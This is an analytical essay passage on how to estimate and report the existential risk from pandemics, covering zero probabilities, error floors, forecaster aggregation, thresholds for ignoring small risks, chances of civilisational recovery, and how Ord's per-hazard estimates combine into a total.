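Lindley also had a practical reason for the rule. Two scientists who disagree can often find an experiment whose result would bring their views closer, but not if one of them is certain that the other is wrong. The XPT biorisk experts and superforecasters gave very different probabilities of extinction from engineered pathogens (1% and 0.01%), yet the same evidence could change both estimates, though not an estimate of zero.

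### Does every possibility need a positive probability?

Philosophers call the general form of this principle regularity. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, defines it as the requirement that a rational person assign zero probability only to what they have ruled out with certainty. David Lewis defended a version of it, arguing that anyone who broke it would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

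Most objections to regularity involve infinity. Greco (2025) describes in *Humility and Complexity* a fair lottery in which any whole number might win. If every number has the same positive chance, however small, enough of them together have a chance above 100%, which is impossible. So each number apparently has to get zero, even though one of them will win. Some philosophers answer that the chances are infinitesimal, which means above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson argued that even infinitesimal chances fail for a coin tossed infinitely many times. Howson (2017) replied in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* that Williamson's argument is mistaken.

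Easwaran also finds a gap in the argument that a probability of zero can never rise. The usual formula divides by the probability of the evidence, so it gives no answer when that probability is zero. Other definitions of conditional probability do give an answer, and the updated probability can be well above zero.

None of this gives much support to assigning pandemics a probability of zero. The number of people is finite, and a disease either kills them all or does not. Nobody would have given a probability of zero to the evidence that might change an analyst's mind, such as a laboratory result or an unusual outbreak.

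Greco's own objection to regularity is more relevant, because it concerns the limits of human attention. Nobody can list every possibility, so people reason with simplified models. A poker player considers the 52 standard cards and ignores the chance that an opponent holds an "earl of quills". The probabilities in a model must add up to 100%, so anything the player leaves out gets zero. Adding a "something else" category does not fully solve the problem, because it is hard to say how likely something unimagined is or what to do about it. Greco thinks open-mindedness mainly means being willing to replace the model when it stops fitting.

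Pandemic models contain such zeros. If an analyst assumes that every dangerous disease spreads from person to person, the model gives zero probability to a mirror bacterium that lives in soil, whether or not the analyst has heard of one. Lindley also accepted simplified models, if people abandon them when the data don't seem to fit. So he and Greco would probably give similar practical advice, despite disagreeing about regularity. This advice is harder to follow with a published table, because readers often cannot tell which zeros are conclusions and which are omissions.

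### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an analyst with a careful argument that pandemics cannot end humanity has to allow for a mistake in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

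X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is not. If the argument concludes that the catastrophe is impossible, P(X | A) is zero and the first term disappears, but the estimate still cannot be lower than the second term.

Suppose an analyst is 99% sure of an argument that pandemics pose no existential risk, and would put the risk at 1% if the argument turned out to be wrong. The floor is then

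0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%. This is the same as the XPT biorisk experts' median for extinction from natural pathogens. An analyst who believed all this and still wrote down zero would be inconsistent.

Error rates in published papers suggest how often careful arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Another study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.

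High stakes do not prevent such errors. In 1954 American scientists tested a nuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit. For CERN's later, larger collider, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause a disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific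 Research* (2017). It is hard to see how anyone could be sure enough of an argument in physics to justify that number as an overall probability.

The Brookhaven argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this after the collider had been running for five years. Their upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original, so the flaw had not made the conclusion wrong.

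If an argument for zero risk fails, the analyst returns to the probability he or she would have given without it, which may still be very low. The floor depends on that probability. Someone who would put the risk at one in a billion without the argument, but is 99% sure it is right, gets a floor of one in 100 billion. Ord and colleagues concede that this probability, P(X | ¬A), is the hardest term to estimate. Their formula is therefore a good reason not to write exactly zero, but it doesn't provide a particular number to use instead.

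### Can more arguments lower the floor?

A second argument lowers the floor if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that are each 99% reliable both fail in one case in 10,000. If the risk is still 1% when both fail, the floor falls from 0.01% to 0.0001%.

The arguments that some people would survive any pandemic are not fully independent. Those about isolation and limited spread both assume that the disease needs people to carry it, so both would fail for a microbe that lived in soil and insects. Having several arguments therefore lowers the floor on the probability of extinction by less than multiplying their individual chances of being wrong would suggest.

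Ord and colleagues grant that doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but they point out that an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

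They also apply the formula to their own paper. In one example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion, and allowing for error raises it to one in a million. If there were a 90% chance that their own method was wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate would still be about one in 10 million, or 100 times the report's figure.

### Forecasters who entered zero

Some participants in the XPT gave probabilities of exactly zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counted them in the forecasts for extinction by 2100.

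| Cause of extinction | Forecasts | Exactly zero | Share | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 3.2% | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 4.3% | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 161 | 10 | 6.2% | 8 |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 159 | 9 | 5.7% | 6 |

The main tournament had no question about extinction from pathogens, because its funders worried that the answers might spread dangerous information. (The medians given earlier come from the separate survey.) So we do not know how many participants would have entered zero for pandemics. But at least five gave a probability of zero to extinction from all causes combined, which implies zero for extinction from disease, natural or engineered.

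Grilo considers these forecasts of zero unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low". That is probably right for most of them, but other participants did enter astronomically low numbers. The smallest positive forecast for nuclear extinction works out at about one in a trillion by 2100. Those who entered zero could have done the same, so they either meant zero or thought the difference too small to matter.

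Superforecasters made up about half of the participants but entered most of the zeros. Their experience with short-term questions may help explain this. Many forecasting contests use scoring rules similar to one Lindley describes, which penalizes a forecast of x by x² if the event does not happen and by (1 − x)² if it does. Someone who believes the chance is 0.01% but enters zero raises the expected penalty by only one hundred-millionth of a point. A forecaster used to such scoring has almost no reason to distinguish zero from 0.01%, even though the difference amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

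### What a zero does to an average

A few zeros can have no effect on a group's estimate or can determine it completely, depending on the type of average. Suppose four forecasters give a risk of 1% and a fifth gives something much lower. The geometric mean in the table below is the fifth root of the product of the five forecasts.

| Fifth forecast | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
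| Zero | 1% | 0.8% | 0 |
| One in a trillion | 1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| One in a million | 1% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| Left out | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With the geometric mean, a single zero makes the group estimate zero, even in a group of a thousand. Replacing zeros with a tiny number avoids this, but the estimate then depends heavily on which number the analyst picks. One in a million and one in a trillion would both appear as zero in most tables, yet they lead to group estimates that differ by a factor of 16.

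Analysts use the geometric mean because forecasts of extinction often differ by many orders of magnitude, and the highest few can dominate an ordinary mean. In the XPT forecasts of nuclear extinction, excluding zeros, the mean is 0.021% a year and the geometric mean is 0.00094%, about 22 times lower.

Grilo left the zeros out of all the averages. This keeps the geometric mean usable, but it removes the most optimistic forecasters, which raises the result. If we replace the ten nuclear zeros with the smallest positive forecast in the data, the geometric mean falls from 0.00094% to about 0.00026% a year. The ordinary mean falls only from 0.021% to about 0.019%.

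The median is the least sensitive of the three because it depends only on the middle of the group. But if more than half the group enters zero, the median is zero, however high the other estimates are. For expected deaths, the ordinary mean is usually the best choice. If each of the five forecasters in the example is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is 0.8%.

### The case for rounding down

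A person can treat a tiny probability as zero when making a decision without believing that it is zero. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes this distinction and says it would be foolish to lower the belief itself to zero. Someone who rounds down only when making decisions can still learn from new evidence, so this kind of rounding is compatible with Cromwell's rule.

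One reason to round down to zero is that giving a very small probability can imply more knowledge than anybody has. Rethink Priorities contrasts the known odds at a well-run casino with uncertainty about what the world is like. A gambler may know that a coin has exactly a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, but the evidence about an unprecedented event may be too coarse to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

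*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) discusses two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it then escapes, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

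This is a good argument against printing a figure as precise as "0.0018%", but a weaker one for printing zero. If the evidence cannot distinguish one in a million from one in 10,000, it cannot distinguish zero from one in 10,000 either, so "below 0.01%" would better describe what is known.

The other defence of rounding down applies even when the odds are known. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Even if you think the stranger is almost certainly lying, multiplying probabilities by benefits means that a large enough promise will always make it worth handing over the wallet. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton argues that because each of us lives only once, it makes sense to avoid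 choices that will very probably turn out badly.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists some proposed thresholds for what counts as a very small probability. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet's threshold was 1 in 144,768, and Monton's is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from natural pathogens is about 1 in 56,000, which is below Buffon's threshold for ignoring a risk but above Condorcet's. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for a global pandemic, one in a million, is below both thresholds but two billion times Monton's. So Monton's position, the best-known modern defence of ignoring small probabilities, doesn't support ignoring pandemics. Ordinary behaviour doesn't support a threshold as high as Buffon's either. *Most small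 probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million.

### Objections to ignoring small probabilities

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who ignore an improbable event also become indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one. An analyst who ignored risks below 1 in 10,000 would not object to a research programme that raised the risk of extinction from 1 in a million to 50 in a million.

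Kosonen shows that simple versions of the rule can also fail to prefer an option that is sometimes better and never worse. Suppose a free and harmless measure would prevent extinction in one unlikely scenario and make no difference in any other. If the scenario's probability is below the threshold, the rule gives no reason to adopt the measure. More refined versions avoid this problem, but people who follow them may make a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

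Rethink Priorities discusses a case from the philosopher Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each make a moderate sacrifice that would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If everyone ignored probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody would make the sacrifice.

Rethink Priorities thinks the case for rounding down to zero is stronger when a small probability reflects ignorance about how the world works, as in Pascal's mugging, than when the odds are known, as with the asteroid. Extinction by pandemic involves both. Nobody knows the odds that a pathogen could be deadly enough to cause extinction, but masks, air filters and refuges would help through well-understood mechanisms, so their effects are less mysterious than the mugger's promise.

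### A threshold depends on how the analyst divides the risk

Suppose the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens is 1% over a century, and an analyst reports any risk below 0.1% as zero. The reported total then depends on how finely the table divides the risk into non-overlapping categories.

| How the analyst divides the risk | Size of each entry | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 1% | 1% |
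| Five equal categories | 0.2% | 1% |
| A hundred equal categories | 0.01% | 0 |
| One category, reported for each year separately | About 0.01% | 0 |

The world is the same in every row. An analyst could reach a hundred categories without meaning to mislead, for instance by pairing each of ten pathogen families with each of ten types of attacker. Kosonen describes the general problem that if we divide outcomes finely enough, each one becomes negligible.

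The last row can lead two analysts to different answers even when they use the same categories. Spread over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate for natural pathogens is about 1 in 4 million a year. Condorcet would ignore that yearly risk but count the risk for the whole period.

Uneven categories also distort comparisons between hazards. If a table has one row for nuclear war but separate rows for influenza, coronaviruses, smallpox and several kinds of engineered pathogen, a threshold is more likely to remove the pandemic rows, even if pandemics and nuclear war are equally dangerous overall. The Lancet Commission does not appear to have published the threshold it used to exclude asteroids and supervolcanoes, so readers cannot tell whether a broader category, such as all natural disasters, would have passed.

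Kosonen considers a less arbitrary way of dividing outcomes, which is to separate two only if someone would prefer one to the other. A person who thinks extinction by plague is exactly as bad as extinction by war would then treat them as one outcome and apply the threshold to the total probability of extinction. The median estimate of that probability in the XPT, with zeros left out, was 0.0287% a year, or about 2.2% by 2100. This is too high to be treated as zero under any of the thresholds Kosonen lists.

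This rule works for a decision about extinction as a whole, but an analyst cannot use it to decide what to print in the row for pandemics. It is safer to keep the unrounded figures for later calculations and print "below 0.1%" where a table would otherwise have a zero. Readers of a table with a hundred such rows could then see that the total might be up to 10%.

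## Could a pandemic with many survivors still ruin humanity's future?

An analyst who puts the chance of extinction by pandemic at zero has not yet shown that pandemics carry no existential risk. Existential catastrophe also covers futures in which people survive but never regain what they lost, like the permanent subsistence world in Greaves's example. The existential component of pandemics therefore has two parts:

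X = E + (C − E) × r

C is the probability that a pandemic becomes a global catastrophe, and E is the probability that one causes extinction. The non-recovery probability, r, is the chance that civilisation never regains its long-term prospects after a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Remote islands and natural resistance to disease are reasons to expect a low E, but they have little bearing on r.

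### Beckstead's two levels

In an Open Philanthropy blog post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead quotes Muehlhauser on "superviruses" in order to disagree with him. Beckstead accepts that humanity's long-term future matters more than anything else, but rejects the usual inference that only extinction is worth worrying about.

Beckstead distinguishes two levels of disaster. A level 1 event, such as an extreme pandemic, kills hundreds of millions of people. A level 2 event, such as a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, ends in extinction. He avoids the term "existential risk" here because the dispute is about whether level 1 events are existential.

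Beckstead multiplies the probability of a level 1 event by the probability that civilisation would never fully recover from it. He calls the second probability highly uncertain and guesses that recovery is "significantly more likely than not". But for every hazard he knows of except AI, level 1 events are much more likely than level 2 events, so he thinks the total threat to the long-term future from level 1 events is in the same rough range as that from level 2 events.

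He has two general reasons to doubt that recovery is assured. Historians disagree about what caused the scientific and industrial progress of the last few centuries, so nobody knows what would stop it. There is also almost no precedent for losing a large share of humanity during that progress. The 1918 influenza killed 3–5% of humanity and the Second World War 2–4%. The Black Death may have killed 17–45%, but it struck before the rapid progress began.

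Beckstead also describes how a pandemic might do lasting damage by disrupting science. Science depends on experienced researchers who pass on skills that aren't in textbooks, and most of these researchers work in a small number of places. A pandemic that hit those places hardest might stall research for decades or end the culture that supports it. During a long stall, another disaster could wipe out humanity, or people could use up the accessible fossil fuels before finding a replacement.

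Politics might also change for the worse. Open societies could lose ground to authoritarian ones, and later technology might make an authoritarian regime permanent. Wars between states could become common again, with better weapons than before. The people who then develop advanced AI might be less careful and work in a more violent world.

A catastrophe could also have good effects. Survivors might take it as a warning and prepare for worse ones, or it might delay dangerous technologies until people were wiser. Beckstead replies that such warnings tend to be narrow. People cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for biosecurity, for example, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He thinks the harms outweigh the benefits but concedes that this would be hard to justify formally.

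These mechanisms are good reasons not to set r at zero, but we can hardly tell from them whether r is 10% or 0.01%. Beckstead doesn't offer a number.

### How likely would non-recovery have to be?

We can at least work out how high r must be for Beckstead's conclusion to hold. The two parts of the existential component are equal when

r = E / (C − E)

The table applies this to the XPT medians. Its combined rows add the figures for natural and engineered pathogens.

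| Group | Pathogens | Catastrophe | Extinction | Break-even non-recovery probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Natural | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters | Engineered | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Superforecasters | Combined | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Biorisk experts | Natural | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Biorisk experts | Engineered | 3% | 1% | 50% |
| Biorisk experts | Combined | 3.85% | 1.01% | 36% |

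The superforecasters' figures imply about 150 catastrophes for every extinction, which fits Beckstead's premise well. If civilisation never recovered from one in 150 of these catastrophes, that would add as much existential risk as extinction does. The experts' figures imply fewer than four catastrophes for every extinction. For failed recoveries to add as much risk as extinction, the experts would have to expect more than a third of the surviving civilisations never to recover, which is hard to reconcile with Beckstead's own guess.

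If r is 5%, the superforecasters' existential component rises more than eightfold, from 0.012% to about 0.1%, while the experts' rises only from 1.01% to 1.15%. So assumptions about recovery make the biggest proportional difference for the people most inclined to put existential risk at zero. Someone who put extinction at exactly zero but accepted the superforecasters' 1.8% for catastrophe would still have an existential component of 0.09%.

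These break-even figures are rough because the sum of two medians is not generally the median of the sum, and adding the probabilities slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe. The earlier cautions about separate surveys and the small number of experts also apply.

A single value of r covers catastrophes of very different severity. In the XPT they range from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of almost everyone, and civilisation would surely recover more easily from the first. Suppose r is 0.1% for nine in ten catastrophes and 5% for the worst tenth. The average is then about 0.6%, just under the superforecasters' break-even, and most of it comes from the worst tenth.

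### Would the survivors die out?

Humanity might fail to recover because the survivors die out within a few decades. Luisa Rodriguez's essay *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) considers three disasters of increasing severity. It defines collapse as the failure, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, transport and government. Rodriguez gave her conclusions in words tied to numerical ranges, which Grilo (2022) quotes in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*.

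| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and severe climate change, as in a nuclear winter | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Both, as after a nuclear and biological war | 10–30% |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not, even without other damage, only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left. Only the first row describes a pandemic on its own. The higher percentages below it partly reflect a ruined climate, so they would overstate the danger from a disease that killed the same number of people.

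In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects hunger and fighting over supplies to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. Leftover goods would keep these people alive for a year to a decade while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects at least 10% of them to keep the means to do so. Humanity would survive, but the collapse would kill nearly as many people as the disease had.

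Her other main argument is that scattered groups would rarely all die out. If 800,000 survivors lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group would be about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same odds for each, it would be 45%. As with the islands discussed earlier, this calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others. But fear of infection could threaten them all by keeping small groups apart until each was too inbred or weak to survive.

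Rodriguez calls the work a first step, and she spent only an hour or two on some parts of it. Her estimates of food supplies are especially shaky. In the essay, she estimates that leftover goods could support billions of people for several months to a year, but in the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said that food from shops and grain reserves might last a week or two after a 50% loss.

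Readers of the essay disagreed about whether a pandemic that killed half of humanity would cause a collapse. One found the idea of a collapse close to nonsensical, because half the people would need half the food and could keep the better half of the farms, oil wells and power stations running. Growing food takes up only about 5% of the world economy, much of it for luxuries such as meat, so there would be plenty of spare workers. Another reader answered that the danger is fear, because workers might not turn up to run the power stations if they expected the disease to kill half of those who caught it, and the army probably couldn't replace them.

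The second reader points out a real weakness in arguments that only count the dead, since industry needs people to keep working during the pandemic as well as after it. But if fear shut down industry for a few months, it would have to cause much more damage than that to prevent recovery permanently.

Grilo combined Rodriguez's ranges with Metaculus forecasts. For a pandemic from synthetic biology that kills between 10% and 95% of humanity, the model gives about a 0.04% chance of extinction afterwards, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' break-even of 0.7%. The result depends on guesses about how the chance of extinction rises with the death toll, but those guesses would have to be badly wrong for the chance to reach 0.7%. If non-recovery matters as much as Beckstead thinks, most of it has to come from something slower than the survivors dying out.

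### Would they rebuild?

Survivors might live on for thousands of years without regaining modern technology. How likely that is depends partly on whether the Industrial Revolution was a lucky accident, and Beckstead found that historians disagree. David Christian told him that some form of industrialisation was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Christian's evidence is that four parts of the world that had little contact with each other, including Afro-Eurasia and the Americas, developed along similar paths at different speeds. Joel Mokyr argued that industrialisation needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without it no other country would have invented antibiotics or computers.

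In a second essay, published in 2022 as an outdated draft, Rodriguez is mostly optimistic that civilisation would recover. People invented farming independently in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects they would do so again. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, but ideas travelled quickly by then, so a second independent one had little chance to occur. Some historians also think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising.

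Unlike their ancestors, survivors would know that engines and vaccines are possible, and they would have books, tools and scrap metal to learn from. But less coal and oil would be easy to reach. Weighing these factors, Rodriguez estimates that recovery would be 3 to 90 times as fast as the original development. Even if people had fallen back to hunting and gathering, recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on a pessimistic one.

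She then asks whether a natural disaster would wipe them out first. She uses a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, the tightest of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bounds on natural extinction. The table below applies that rate to several recovery times.

| Time to recover | Chance that a natural disaster causes extinction first |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% |
| 3,700 years | 0.4% |
| 33,000 years | 3.7% |
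| 90,000 years | 10% |

The last row uses Rodriguez's pessimistic estimate of how long it would take to get from farming to industrialisation if survivors had no help from the old world. She leaves that case out of her own summary, which puts the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%.

On this model, every catastrophe would have to cause a delay of nearly 6,000 years for the non-recovery probability to reach the superforecasters' break-even of 0.7%. That seems far too long for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves every city standing. Even if one catastrophe in ten sent the survivors back to hunting and gathering for 33,000 years, the non-recovery probability would be about 0.4%.

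But the calculation counts only natural threats and leaves out war, engineered weapons and permanent dictatorship, the dangers Beckstead stresses. It also measures recovery by technology, so a society could count as recovered once it had rebuilt all its factories, even under a regime nobody could ever remove. Rodriguez herself now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than the draft implies, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

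### Pandemics as an existential risk factor

A pandemic could raise existential risk without causing a collapse. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls something an "existential risk factor" if it makes existential catastrophe more likely, whether or not it could cause one by itself. His main example is war between great powers, which would probably not end humanity but might lead countries to build and use weapons that could. It would also make cooperation against other dangers harder.

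The existential risk that a factor adds is

P(F) × [P(X | F) − P(X | ¬F)]

Suppose that other hazards carry a 10% existential risk over the rest of the century, and that a pandemic catastrophe would raise this to 11% by leaving governments poorer and more hostile to one another. The superforecasters put the chance of such a pandemic at 1.8%, so this effect adds 0.018 percentage points to existential risk. That is more than the 0.012% chance they gave to extinction by disease.

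The size of the effect depends on how dangerous the other hazards are. To match the superforecasters' estimate of direct risk, a pandemic would have to raise the risk from other hazards over the rest of the century by about 0.7 percentage points. That is an increase of about a fifteenth for someone who puts the other hazards at 10%, but about two-thirds for someone who puts them at 1%.

Smaller pandemics could matter in the same way because they are much more common. At the annual rate given earlier, there is about an 86% chance of at least one pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 over 75 years. If such a pandemic raised the existential risk from other hazards by 0.01 percentage points, an 86% chance of one would add nearly 0.009 percentage points to the total risk. Nobody has measured such an effect, and it would be too small to detect.

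A partial collapse might even be more dangerous than a total one. A reader of Rodriguez's first essay pointed out that some groups could regain access to nuclear or biological weapons before they had rebuilt treaties, chains of command or a stable balance of power. After billions of deaths, some would also want revenge. Rodriguez had assumed that fighting would mostly stop once there was enough food for everyone, but many wars have had other causes.

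The term "risk factor" implies that a pandemic would raise the risk from other hazards, but this is uncertain. A pandemic could lower that risk by slowing the development of dangerous technology or frightening governments into cooperating. Beckstead's judgement that the bad effects would dominate is unproven but seems reasonable, since poverty and mistrust rarely make people more careful.

### Would the lost population ever come back?

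Beckstead's case depends on damage to science and politics. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue instead from permanent effects of the deaths themselves. They start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a disaster that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two disasters was greater than the difference between peace and the first disaster, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. His reasoning holds only if the population would eventually recover from the 99% disaster.

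Humanity might not regain its numbers after a pandemic that killed 90% of people. Rodriguez told Wiblin that recovery would take roughly a century at the fastest growth on record, about 2.2% a year in the 1960s, and about 240 years at what she took to be the pace of farming societies. But the 240-year estimate implies growth of almost 1% a year, far above the average before industrialisation, and people in many countries now have too few children to replace themselves.

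Alexandrie and Eden measure lasting effects with what they call the long-term value ratio:

ratio = share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

The ratio here is the share of humanity's future lost divided by the share of people killed. Extinction takes 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. A disaster followed by a quick and full recovery has a ratio near zero. If a pandemic killed half of humanity and the population forever stayed at half the size it would otherwise have been, the ratio would again be 1.

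They then compare three standard models of how people decide how many children to have. For a pandemic that kills people but leaves farms and factories intact, the models give very different results.

| Model | What limits or drives births | Long-run effect of the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Scarce natural resources | Population returns to its old level |
| Social determinants | Norms about family size | Population stays lower by the same share |
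| Barro-Becker | Parents' income and the cost of their time | Partial recovery after small losses, further decline after large ones |

In the Malthusian model, each survivor has more land, so survivors become richer and have more children until land is scarce again. In the social determinants model, survivors want the same number of children as before, so the birth rate does not rise to make up the loss.

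In the Barro-Becker model, a shortage of workers raises wages, which has two opposing effects on how many children people have. Children become more affordable, but time away from work to raise them costs more in lost wages. When Alexandrie and Eden put typical values into the model, the first effect was stronger after losses below about 13% of the population, and the second was stronger after larger losses. The ratio of the long-run population loss to the initial loss was highest when about 35% of people died. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a forum post on the version that appeared as a book chapter in 2025, puts that peak at just under 2.4. At that ratio, a pandemic that killed 35% of humanity would lower the long-run population by more than 80%.

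Although two people in three would survive such a pandemic, it might count as existential under the expected-value definition that Greaves favours, if "a large fraction" means half. Alexandrie and Eden caution against relying on the exact numbers and claim only that some disasters short of extinction could have a ratio above 1.

In a later summary, Alexandrie contrasts a pandemic, a "pure population shock", with a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the capital, each survivor would have about as much capital to work with as before, so wages would not change. In both the social determinants and Barro-Becker models, people would then have as many children as they would have without the war, and the population would stay at half the size it would otherwise have been. A pandemic's long-run effect could be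 smaller or larger than this, depending on which model is right.

The argument holds only if the forces that determine family size stay the same for an extremely long time. Norms about children have changed enormously in the past century, and new technology might change how people reproduce. If a pandemic killed half of humanity but the population recovered after 500 years, it would reduce the number of future lives by at most about 0.03%, assuming a future that lasted a million years at a steady population size. Alexandrie and Eden also note that Malthusian limits could return, either because evolution favours people who want large families or because AI-driven growth runs into shortages of energy and land. In that case the population would recover.

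Wages rose after the Black Death, as all three models would predict, and Europe's population eventually recovered. But medieval Europe depended on scarce farmland, the setting where the Malthusian model works best, so it provides little evidence about societies where people get richer and have fewer children.

One of Alexandrie and Eden's examples shows how much such estimates depend on assuming that a change in population is permanent. They imagine a charity that saves a life with malaria nets for $5,000 and adds $40,000 of capital so that the extra person doesn't lower anyone's wages. If the population stays larger by one part in 8 billion for ever, and we expect 10²⁴ future lives, each life saved today leads to about 100 trillion more. The scheme would then be about 1,000 times as cost-effective as an earlier estimate for biosecurity spending. They warn readers not to take this literally,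 and the result is at least as good a reason to doubt that such effects last for ever as to fund the scheme.

Their ranking of disasters also assumes that the value of the future rises in proportion to the number of good lives in it. Someone who cares more about whether civilisation remains free and capable might regard a permanently smaller population as no great loss. Inferring from a high ratio that money would be well spent also assumes that governments already divide their spending so that an extra dollar protects the same number of present lives whichever risk it goes to, but governments often base their spending on the most recent crisis.

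The forum post adds that nobody can buy protection against only a 35% pandemic. Better masks or faster vaccines make mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks all less likely or less deadly, so any real programme's ratio averages over all of them. This makes it harder to show that preventing large pandemics is better than preventing extinction, and equally hard to show the opposite.

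## How do the figures for separate hazards combine into a total?

Adding up the rows of a risk table gives roughly the right total when every risk is small. It fails when the risks are large: two hazards that each had a 60% chance of ending humanity this century would add up to 120%. The correct method starts from the chances of escape. Humanity keeps its future only if it avoids every hazard, so if the hazards are independent (whether one strikes has no bearing on whether another does), the total risk is

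P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the existential component of one hazard. Two risks of 60% give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. Two risks of 1% give 1.99%, which is so close to the sum that the difference hardly matters.

### Ord's table

*The Precipice* estimates the existential risk from eleven sources over the next century. Most of these estimates are in Aird's (2020) database, and Aird discusses the others in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. For each row, the last column below gives the total that the formula produces from Ord's numbers when that row is set to zero. With every row included, the total is 17.85%.

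| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Total with this row at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 8.72% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 15.01% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 15.01% |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 16.17% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 17.76% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 17.76% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 17.76% |
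| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 17.84% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 17.84% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million | 17.85% |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion | 17.85% |

(The decimals are there only to make small changes visible.)

Ord gives a total of about 1 in 6, or 17%. The formula gives 1 in 5.6, or 18%, and simple addition gives 1 in 5.3, or 19%. These differences are not evidence of a mistake, because the entries are round numbers and Ord warns that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird thinks even that warning sounds too confident.

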